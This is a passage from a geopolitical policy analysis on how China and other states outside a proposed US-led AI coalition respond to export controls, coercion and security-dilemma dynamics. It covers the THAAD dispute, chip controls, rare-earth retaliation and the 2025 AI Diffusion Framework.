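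China's 2026 texts responded to a more specific problem, restrictions on access to American AI. On 12 June the US administration blocked non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, which led the company to suspend access to them everywhere. Later that month the G7 met without China and discussed giving only trustworthy allies access to American AI systems. During the meeting, Quartz reported, Beijing released a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, which criticised trade wars and emphasised support for developing economies. At the launch, a senior economic official, Zhao Haibing, attacked "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development".

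In July, Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the United Nations office in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products independently. He added that countries "should not be coerced into taking sides", as Zhang reported for a state news service. Later that month, China submitted a position paper on cyber governance in New York that made the same argument at greater length. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that the position paper claims for every country the right to choose its own AI products and path of AI development. It also opposes exclusive arrangements and the pursuit of hegemony "in the name of national priority".

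Since 2023, the emphasis of China's argument had moved from building AI to choosing whose AI to buy. This suited China, which by 2026 had good, cheap models to offer. It also made the argument more useful to other outsiders, because a hedging state that will never train a frontier model still has to choose a supplier. Xiao (2026), who helps run an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents the argument sympathetically in *China's vision for global AI governance*. Xiao notes that many developing countries have more urgent concerns than governing frontier models, such as health care, education and farming.

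### Which stabilization measures China rejects

These texts make Chinese officials' positions on most of the six kinds of coalition measures fairly clear, although the officials did not write them as replies to a list of such measures.

| Stabilization measure | China's official position | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening defences | Accepts it, and wants AI to act as a "shield" for cybersecurity | Whether giving defensive models only to allies makes an "exclusive group" |
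| Refusing to sell | Rejects it as obstruction, monopoly or unilateral coercion | Whether any refusal on security grounds is acceptable |
| Selling on conditions | Rejects ideological conditions, but accepts common rules that states agree together | Whether agreed rules could include foreign inspectors |
| Pressing third countries to align | Rejects it outright | Which forms of persuasion count as pressure |
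| Monitoring or cyber operations | Rejects the use of AI to interfere in internal affairs | Whether ordinary spying on AI laboratories counts |
| Disabling AI systems | Rejects cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Whether a data centre that trains AI is critical infrastructure |

China also accepts more oversight than one might expect from its language about hegemony. In the Initiative, the foreign ministry supports testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk, and wants people to be able to review, monitor and trace AI and always keep it under human control. It also asks states to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and supports discussions within the United Nations framework about an international institution to govern AI. The position paper of July 2026 goes further and proposes a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity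 risks of large models.

A coalition interested in safety would want much the same tests. The disagreement is about who writes the standard and what happens when a state refuses to follow it. China wants wide participation, "consensus-based decision-making" and a gradual approach that respects differences between countries' policies. If consensus means nobody objects, every state, including China, has a veto. A government could also support a global testing standard while insisting on testing its own companies' models and reporting the results itself. Self-testing would be much less intrusive than the inspections a rival would need to check a limit on recursive self-improvement.

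China's signature on a testing standard would be weak evidence that Beijing meant to follow it. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance, and Huang observes that the pledge would have banned China's own practices.

### Lithuania, Australia and Ukraine

China's treatment of smaller states is a harder test of the doctrine. In November 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the more usual "Taipei". Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so it could argue that Lithuania had interfered first. It downgraded diplomatic relations, which was unfriendly but lawful. Then Lithuanian exporters found that their country had disappeared from China's customs system, and companies elsewhere in Europe reported pressure to stop using Lithuanian parts. China denied coercing anyone. The European Union brought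 a case at the World Trade Organization in January 2022, suspended it two years later and then let it lapse.

The reported pressure on other European companies is the most relevant part. A German manufacturer that has to choose between its Lithuanian supplier and its Chinese customers is in the position that Jia later said no country should be in.

Australia angered Beijing in April 2020 by calling for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China soon placed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, which it justified as ordinary anti-dumping measures, and obstructed imports of coal, lobster and other goods. In November the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances, including hostile media coverage, public funding for a think tank critical of China, and Australia's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G networks. Press coverage is an internal affair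 by almost any definition, and choosing a network supplier is very close to the independent choice of technology that China now defends for AI. By the end of 2024 Beijing had lifted most of the restrictions, although Australia had kept its ban on Huawei.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 plainly violated the principles of territorial integrity and non-aggression. China said that states should respect Ukraine's sovereignty, but also that Russia had legitimate security concerns. It abstained when the Security Council and the General Assembly voted on resolutions deploring the invasion. Its twelve-point paper of February 2023 began with respect for the sovereignty of all countries but did not mention Russia's invasion. The Five Principles also prohibit aggression, and a state can condemn an invasion without interfering in anybody's internal affairs, so it is a weak defence of Beijing to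 say that non-interference requires neutrality in other states' quarrels. Small countries therefore have reason to doubt that China would dependably defend their sovereignty.

### China's own controls on AI exports

China's own AI policy is the most direct test of its non-interference doctrine. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, Beijing began to require permits for exports of some AI technology. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) lists speech and text recognition and personalised recommendations among the restricted technologies. Three years later, China endorsed open-source AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative, shortly after blocking Hugging Face, where many developers share it.

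In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, a leading developer, to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* said the talks covered closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cautioned that the report was far from conclusive, since the limits might apply only to future models or never take effect.

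China followed with a formal proposal in October, open for public consultation until 15 November. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. It would restrict exports of core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The commerce ministry wants to stop malicious groups from using the technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services online, but Indian businesses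 that rely on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models now face uncertainty about future releases.

In January 2025 the same ministry had objected to American export rules for AI chips and model parameters. People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) quotes the ministry's complaint that Washington was stretching the concept of national security, misusing export controls and obstructing third parties' normal trade with China. The rules covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and exempted open-weight ones, and Washington withdrew them four months later. Shivam cites a report that the Chinese draft also uses 10^26 as one of its thresholds.

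The American rules sorted countries into tiers and gave close allies the easiest access, whereas the reported Chinese thresholds depend on the model and not on the buyer's political system. Beijing can therefore claim that it is drawing no ideological lines, but it can no longer argue very convincingly that withholding advanced AI for security reasons in itself violates other countries' rights.

### Whether inconsistency defeats the objection

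A rule can be sound even if the state that invokes it also breaks it. The International Court of Justice addressed a related problem in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, since states had often broken the rule of non-intervention. It reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends a breach by claiming an exception. China's denials over Lithuania and its anti-dumping explanation for the Australian tariffs confirm the rule in a similar way. Beijing did not claim a right to coerce either country, and it would presumably have been more open about its actions if it thought such a right existed.

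Other states outside a coalition can raise the objection independently of China. If a coalition threatens Brazil or Kenya to make it drop a Chinese supplier, that government can complain of coercion, and China's behaviour towards Lithuania does not rebut the complaint.

The argument for a right to be supplied is weaker. China has to persuade others that a duty to sell advanced chips should exist, and its own draft controls suggest that it would not accept such a duty. China could still make a narrower objection to controls that aim to keep one country permanently behind, or that punish third countries for trading with it. The coalition would have to answer that objection, because Anthropic openly hopes for a lasting lead over China and Amodei wants to make staying outside the coalition less attractive.

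How sincerely Beijing believes in non-interference also affects whether it would accept intrusive inspection. If it held the principle sacred, it would refuse whatever it was offered, but its record fits better with a government that finds the principle useful and may give up part of it for something it wants more. A coalition therefore has some reason to hope for a bargain, and hedging states have a reason to doubt that China would respect their choices if it led in AI.

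### China's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Around the start of September 2026, before Amodei called for slower progress that month, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for AI talks with Washington. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post's demand for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The post also demanded that the United States first show that any rules bind its own companies, by investigating firms such as Anthropic and submitting them to independent audits. It proposed joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

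The demand about American companies resembles the reciprocity test that Drexler's scheme suggests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute in Washington, thinks the United States already meets much of it. Several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI from January 2028. But the federal government's testing arrangements for new models were still secret in September, so a Chinese official would have had to accept a good deal without being able to check it.

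China officially replied to the slowdown calls on 15 September. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun neither endorsed nor rejected a slower pace. He said that rapid progress made it more important to strengthen safeguards and prevent AI from getting out of control, and pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Guo thus accepted much of Amodei's account of the danger but disagreed about who should respond to it.

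Beijing may have selfish reasons to take the danger seriously. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party's main interest is staying in power and that an out-of-control AI could threaten it. The party probably believes it can manage Chinese laboratories, and so has more to fear from an American company that releases a model too soon. This is informed speculation, but it fits the demand that Washington regulate its own companies first. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was less hopeful, saying on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

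### What the US-China AI dialogue has produced

The Chinese and US governments discussed AI around 20 September, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden.

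A few days later, when Xi visited Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing wrote "AI". Asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Letting each government present the agreement in its own terms must have made it easier to sign.

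The channel still needs much work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

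In November Bessent was more ambitious, expecting the dialogue to include exchanges of best practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is thin. No written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi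 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and spoke in favour of cooperation on AI safety. Beijing is evidently willing to discuss AI risks with a government that continues to apply the measure Beijing most dislikes, provided the talks are between equals.

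It is uncertain how much equal treatment contributed. Beijing also wanted tariff cuts and a longer trade truce, and might have agreed to talk about AI to get them. The measures it has accepted so far, a hotline and a general commitment to human control, require no foreign inspectors and set no limit on what Chinese laboratories may build, so it is not yet clear whether China would accept intrusive verification from an equal.

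The dialogue also fits poorly with Beijing's position that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Most of the countries whose equal voice China defends in New York and Geneva take no part in the dialogue.

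## Whether outsiders read defensive measures as threats

A state may resist the coalition out of fear as well as principle. Coalition members might see an export control or a cyberdefence programme as self-protection, while an excluded government sees preparation for an attack or a plan to keep it weak. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. They developed the idea mainly for armies and navies, so it needs some adapting for AI.

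### Jervis's two questions

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that many measures a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. States rarely have an option like putting bars on the windows of a house, which protects the owner without threatening the neighbours. Between the world wars, for example, Britain wanted a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald said that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Even if he meant it, Japan still had to consider what the British fleet could do, and MacDonald could not speak for later British governments.

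For Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends largely on two questions. One is whether defence has the advantage over offence. It does if a state can offset a dollar of its rival's attacking forces for less than a dollar, and if it does better to wait for an attack than to strike first. The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. A fixed fortress cannot invade anybody, whereas a tank can defend a border or cross it. The answers combine into four cases:

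| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell defence from offence** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | Milder dilemma: arming adds more to a state's own safety than it takes from others |
| **States can tell defence from offence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: an offensive build-up gives others warning | Safest: peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

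Jervis thought that in most periods defence had the advantage but was hard to tell from offence. Europe before 1914 came closer to the most dangerous case, mainly because its leaders wrongly believed that a quick attack would win. Trenches and machine guns then stopped their armies. States can therefore suffer the worst of the security dilemma because of what they believe about a technology. This is a reason for concern about AI, since nobody has yet fought a war with very advanced systems.

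Defensive equipment can also support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel as it did in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. If two states can each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons, neither dares to attack first. But a state with an effective shield over its own cities could threaten the other without fearing retaliation, so Jervis counts such a shield as offensive.

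AI that finds software flaws is hard to place in the table. The coalition can use a model such as Claude Mythos Preview to repair its own software or to break into other people's, and an outsider cannot easily tell which it is doing. A published repair is easier to interpret, because it protects everyone who installs it and attacks nobody. A flaw that a government keeps secret looks much more threatening. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a secret flaw depends on surprise because it is useless once the target has found and repaired it. It is unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, but many hospitals and small governments install repairs slowly or not at all.

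### Whether AI could make defence recognisable

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler claims that AI-designed defences and AI-aided inspection could move the world from Jervis's most dangerous case to his safest. He proposes redirecting the arms race so that defence contractors, intelligence agencies and military laboratories work on defensive systems and verification, and he expects much of what they built for offence to carry over.

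If a country can easily convert an offensive programme into a defensive one, it is easier to persuade the people who profit from the race to accept the change, but the country can probably also convert the programme back. A fortress remains defensive, whereas a factory that makes defensive drones might need only new software to make offensive ones. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking, and the other side would need enough time to respond if they found that a programme had been converted back.

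Thorough checking also intrudes on sovereignty. Drexler suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere to prevent an engineered pandemic. Nobody could use such a system to conquer a country, so it counts as defensive. But it would have to operate inside every country with a gene synthesis industry, and whoever ran it would learn a great deal about other countries' research. A small state might prefer the risk of a pandemic, or at least insist on a say in who runs the system.

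A coalition that openly seeks military superiority alarms the outsiders Drexler wants to reassure. Jervis warns that a state that becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than most others can then exploit them. Other states that feel more vulnerable will then arm themselves, and cooperation becomes less likely.

Jervis points out that single dominant nations, such as Napoleon's France, have waged most great campaigns of conquest, while coalitions of roughly equal states have usually defended the existing order because their members would quarrel over the gains. An entente of many democracies might therefore be less frightening than a single superpower. This argument would be more convincing if the members were closer to equal. At present the United States has most of the computing capacity, so an outsider would reasonably pay most attention to what the US government wants.

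### Missile defence in South Korea

On 8 July 2016, South Korea and the United States announced that they would deploy Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American missile defence system (38 North, *THAAD*, 2017). By then North Korea had tested dozens of missiles under Kim Jong Un. In 2017 US forces installed one battery, with launchers and a powerful radar, on a golf course in the south-east of South Korea. The South Korean government had obtained the land in a swap with Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate.

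The interceptors themselves could do little to China. *Missile defense and strategic stability* (Sankaran and Fearey, 2017) puts their range at about 200 kilometres and their maximum altitude at about 150 kilometres. North Korea may have had a thousand missiles, and one battery could stop only a small barrage.

China objected mainly to the radar, for reasons Li (2016) explains in *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK*. A nuclear warhead is usually a smooth cone that reflects little radar energy from the front but much more from the back. A radar in South Korea would see the backs of Chinese warheads as they flew over north-eastern China. In peacetime it could watch Chinese missile tests and help the United States learn to tell real warheads from decoys. In a nuclear war it could track a missile bound for America soon after launch, giving American interceptors more time and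 more attempts to hit it. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relied on some of them getting through.

Li calls this a security dilemma, because neither South Korea nor China meant to threaten the other. He thought China might start firing its test missiles eastward, towards the East China Sea, to hide the backs of the warheads, and that this would alarm South Korea in turn. He proposed guiding the same interceptors with the Israeli Green Pine radar or something similar, which could cover North Korea without reaching as far into China.

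Sankaran and Fearey reject the technical case. Fearey directed the national security office at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, though the article does not represent the laboratory's views. They calculate that the radar could track a typical warhead at about 800 kilometres under generous assumptions and about 600 under more realistic ones. From a site near Seoul, it would briefly detect a missile on only one of the Chinese flight paths they plotted, and China could avoid even that by firing the missile higher. American satellites could already detect the launches.

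These calculations depend on the warhead's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. The 800-kilometre figure assumes a cross-section of 0.01 square metres, and the highest value used is 0.025. Li argues that the back of a warhead has a much larger cross-section than the front. A radar's range grows with the fourth root of the target's cross-section, so if the back's were ten times as large, the range would rise from 800 kilometres to about 1,400. To prove that the radar was dangerous, China would have had to reveal its warheads' cross-sections, which it wanted to keep secret.

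In early 2016 the United States offered China a technical briefing on the THAAD missile defense system. Hong Lei, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that China did not view the matter "as simply a technical one" and that the system exceeded the normal defensive needs of the Korean peninsula. Sankaran and Fearey conclude that China's real worry was probably the growth of the American alliance system around it. If so, a better briefing on radar would not have helped, though a state can also sincerely fear encirclement.

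Each side also treated the other's position as evidence of bad faith. According to ICAS's *THAAD Deployment in South Korea*, Chinese analysts could not see how the system would help against North Korea and inferred that China was its target. Americans who could not understand the Chinese objection assumed that Beijing wanted to weaken the alliance or limit American defences in general.

### What China's retaliation cost

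China retaliated more against South Korea, which hosted the THAAD system, than against the United States, which owned it. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* describes the campaign. By August 2017 Chinese authorities had closed 74 of Lotte's 112 supermarkets in China, mostly for alleged fire safety violations. The chain's sales there fell by 76.9 percent that year, and Lotte lost an estimated $1.78 billion in total. Officials told travel agencies, apparently by word of mouth, to stop selling group tours to South Korea. Chinese tourist arrivals fell by 48.3 percent in 2017, costing an estimated $15.6 billion in revenue. Chinese broadcasters and concert promoters dropped South Korean performers.

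Beijing denied responsibility and said the deployment had upset the Chinese public. Government pressure is indeed hard to separate from consumer boycotts and ordinary competition. Hyundai and Kia's sales in China fell by more than 30 percent in 2017, but cheaper Chinese cars had been taking their customers before the dispute. KEI's *Troy Stangarone on the Consequences of China's Informal Sanctions on South Korea* (2018) also points to market trends, but concludes that China's actions clearly made matters worse for South Korean companies.

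South Korea's total exports to China nevertheless rose by almost 15 percent in 2017, and its semiconductor exports to China more than doubled. The Asan Forum attributes this to differences in how easily each side could do without each kind of trade. Chinese tourists could go to Thailand instead, but South Korean hotels could not quickly replace them. Chinese electronics factories needed South Korean chips, so Beijing did not restrict them.

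In October 2017 South Korea said it would accept no more THAAD batteries, join no regional American missile defence system and form no three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. China agreed to restore normal relations, although the existing battery stayed. China may have limited further defence cooperation, but it considerably damaged its reputation in South Korea. A country thinking of hosting the coalition's data centres or cyberdefences could conclude that it might suffer for a decision made largely in Washington.

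### Chip controls and their purpose

Export controls fit Jervis's scheme less well than a missile battery does, because they are meant to weaken the other side. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said it wanted to stop China from using American technology for advanced weapons and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, however, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

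Beijing believed the broader aim was the real one. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. The Cairo Review also argues that the military justification is weak, because the companies developing China's best models are civilian and have few or no links to the armed forces. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, however, argues that the first advanced chips to arrive legally would go to military uses, because Chinese users could not run sensitive or military work in data centres abroad. The same chip can be used by a hospital or an army, so outsiders and exporters each have to guess the other's intentions.

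The administration's later decisions made the narrower aim harder to believe. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The Elcano Royal Institute sees this as part of a "moving gap" strategy, in which China may buy a generation of chips once the United States has moved on to the next. Under this strategy, the sales help pay for newer chips and keep China permanently behind. This makes more sense as a way to stay ahead in a technology race than as a way to keep dangerous equipment from a hostile army.

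Some supporters of the controls openly want a lasting gap. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee days before the H200 decision that the main question was how America could keep China behind in these technologies "for as long as possible". He is Anthropic's head of national security and worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. He opposed selling H200-class chips to China because he thinks the country that leads in AI will shape the global order.

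China's reading of the controls is therefore at least partly correct. In a pure security dilemma, neither side wants to weaken the other, and better information could reassure both. But the advocates here do want China to be weaker in AI, though they believe this would make the world safer. Jervis considered the dilemma almost insoluble once a government decides that its own security requires others to be insecure. A coalition could still reduce China's fear by saying what its lead is for and what would end the controls, but telling Beijing that the controls are purely defensive is unlikely to work.

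### Domestic chips and smuggling

China has responded by trying to need fewer American chips. It had wanted its own semiconductor industry long before 2022 and set up a large state investment fund in 2014. In 2024, with the controls in place, it added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. By November 2025 Beijing had barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent a few years earlier to almost nothing. Beijing evidently regards dependence on an American supplier as a danger in itself, since it is refusing chips that its own companies want.

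Chinese buyers have also obtained banned chips through intermediaries. The Elcano Royal Institute mentions routes through the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. For comparison, a US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If the middle estimate is about right, smuggling was a significant source of supply.

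### Retaliation with minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. In 2024 it produced 91 percent of the world's refined magnet rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and electronics, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that observers widely saw this as retaliation for Biden's latest chip restrictions. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

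On 9 October 2025 China went much further. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a Romanian report, describes a rule that would have required foreign manufacturers to get Beijing's permission to export a product if the controlled Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 percent of it, or if it was made with Chinese rare-earth technology. A carmaker in Brazil or a magnet factory in Vietnam would have had to comply. The United States has long controlled some foreign products made with American technology, so China was copying an instrument it had criticised.

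Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff in response. At the end of the month, he and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States reportedly agreed to delay its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended export restrictions to subsidiaries at least half-owned by blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). Beijing had apparently postponed an extension of American export controls by threatening mineral supplies.

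The truce now depends on short extensions. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. On 24 November, it extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January. Ordinary licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain, according to an analyst quoted by VOA. American officials have complained that China has not fully kept its promises on minerals, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

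Not all of this follows from AI policy. The April 2025 licences came after tariffs, and China might have used its control over minerals in a trade war even without restrictions on chips. But the dispute shows that export controls can give a rival a grievance and a reason to find out what the coalition cannot do without.

### The American lead in computing power

Supporters can reply that the backlash was worth it because the controls worked. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many. China cannot legally buy the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, and it struggles to make good substitutes in quantity. In April 2025 Xi acknowledged gaps in "key core technologies".

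Three estimates put the United States well ahead of China in computing power, but by very different margins. Chhabra's two figures imply that American companies produce about 400 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Anthropic cites a projection for 2026 that puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia, a 25-fold gap between those two companies. By The Korea Times' figures, the United States has only five times as much computing capacity as China. This last figure should be smaller because it covers chips in use, including foreign ones that China bought or smuggled in.

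It is harder to say how much of this lead comes from the controls. China was already behind in making advanced chips before October 2022, and the Netherlands had blocked exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China in 2019. Without the later controls, though, Chinese companies could have bought as many of Nvidia's best chips as they could afford. The controls probably did more to limit computing power in Chinese data centres than to stop Chinese laboratories from building good models. The Cairo Review cites the models that DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 as evidence that Chinese developers could work around the shortage.

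The controls may have both preserved a lead and provoked a backlash. Someone who expects decisive AI within a few years might accept several years of trouble over minerals in exchange for the lead. If decisive AI is further off, China has more time to build its own chip industry, and the coalition may have less influence over China than it did before the controls.

### How each kind of outsider would probably react

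The predictions below are inferences from Jervis's framework and the two cases, not statements by governments. They are most reliable for the rival, since both cases concern China.

| Stabilization measure | Rival | Hedger | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening defences | Tolerable, unless it would let the coalition attack without fear of a reply | Useful, if access does not require taking sides | Welcome, if it can afford and run the tools |
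| Refusing to sell | A plan to keep it behind | A sign that its own supplies could be next | A higher price or a longer wait |
| Selling on conditions | A way to inspect or control its industry | Acceptable if members obey the same terms | Dependence that it may have to accept |
| Pressing third countries to align | Encirclement | A direct threat to its independence | Pressure to join someone else's quarrel |
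| Monitoring or cyber operations | Possible preparation for sabotage | A violation, especially if its own data centres are targets | Alarming if it finds out |
| Disabling AI systems | An attack that calls for retaliation | A precedent for attacks on others | A danger of accidental damage |

A rival's reaction to defences depends on how strong they are. China would have little reason to fear better software in an American hospital, but much more reason to fear cyberdefences so good that the United States could attack Chinese networks without worrying about a counterattack. A missile shield looked offensive during the Cold War for the same reason. Sharing security fixes with everyone would reduce the fear, but it would also help China defend itself.

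Refusing to sell chips to China would probably worry a hedging state more than the immediate effects justify. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes the "allies" in Pax Silica, who help build the supply chain, from "clients", who may buy from it but would come second in a crisis. A hedging state that sees China lose access to chips has reason to ask what priority it would get itself. It may keep a Chinese supplier as insurance even if the American chips are better.

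Conditions of sale would be less threatening if inspectors could see only what they needed. Li's proposal for a weaker radar suggests how this might work for AI. A shorter-range radar could cover North Korea without reaching far into China, and a chip could similarly report which country it was in without revealing what its owner was computing. But inspectors could learn very little from a chip's location about whether its owner was training a dangerous model.

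Conditions about domestic politics would be harder to accept. Jervis describes how Metternich, the nineteenth-century Austrian statesman, justified supervising the politics of the Italian states. Metternich reasoned that a false step inside one state could disturb its neighbours, so the great powers had a duty to prevent it. Austria sincerely feared that revolution would spread, but this did little to reassure the governments it supervised. A hedger or bystander could see a coalition's rules against AI-powered repression as those governments saw Austria's supervision, even if it had no wish to repress anyone.

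Cyber operations are alarming because an intruder who can watch a computer system can often also damage it. If Chinese engineers found American software in an AI data centre, they could not be sure whether it was meant to detect dangerous training or to shut the centre down later. In a crisis, they might assume it was meant for sabotage. A coalition that wanted only information would do better with agreed inspections, if the other state would accept them.

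Bystanders have the least reason to think the coalition is targeting them, but its operations could still harm them by accident. The Stuxnet worm, for example, infected computers in Indonesia and India as well as Iran. An operation against an AI system could cause wider harm if hospitals or banks in other countries relied on the same data centre.

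## How states responded when asked to choose a side in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, governments outside the two leading AI powers have been asked several times to choose between them. The United States first tried quotas and then invitations, and in the summer of 2026 its diplomats drafted an ultimatum. China set up a rival organisation that asked for much less.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

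On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, a global rule on exports of advanced AI chips that sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy almost freely. The bottom tier was about two dozen states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which could buy almost nothing. About 120 countries were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

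Each middle-tier country had a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips until the end of 2027. Its government could double the quota by signing an agreement with Washington that brought its export controls and technology security closer to American ones. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the quota, so the limit would not have affected many of these countries. The rule mattered most to countries that hoped to build large data centres, and it gave them a clear incentive to adopt American policies.

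The loudest protests came from American allies. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and seventeen in the middle, although they all share a single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Polish ministers also objected, since Poland is in NATO and hosts thousands of American troops. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle tier doubted whether they could get enough American chips and might turn to China. Microsoft wanted to sell to those customers, but European governments had voiced much the same worry.

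On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". That was the protesters' main complaint, but American chipmakers had also lobbied against the rule, and the new administration had little attachment to Biden's policies. No middle-tier government had to decide whether to sign an agreement for a larger quota, so the episode shows that states resent a low rank but not how much they would give up to escape it.

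The US Commerce Department kept pressing states to choose a side even as it dropped the tiers. The same day, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls. It softened the wording after China protested. A week after the warning, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would build a national AI system on Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day without explanation.

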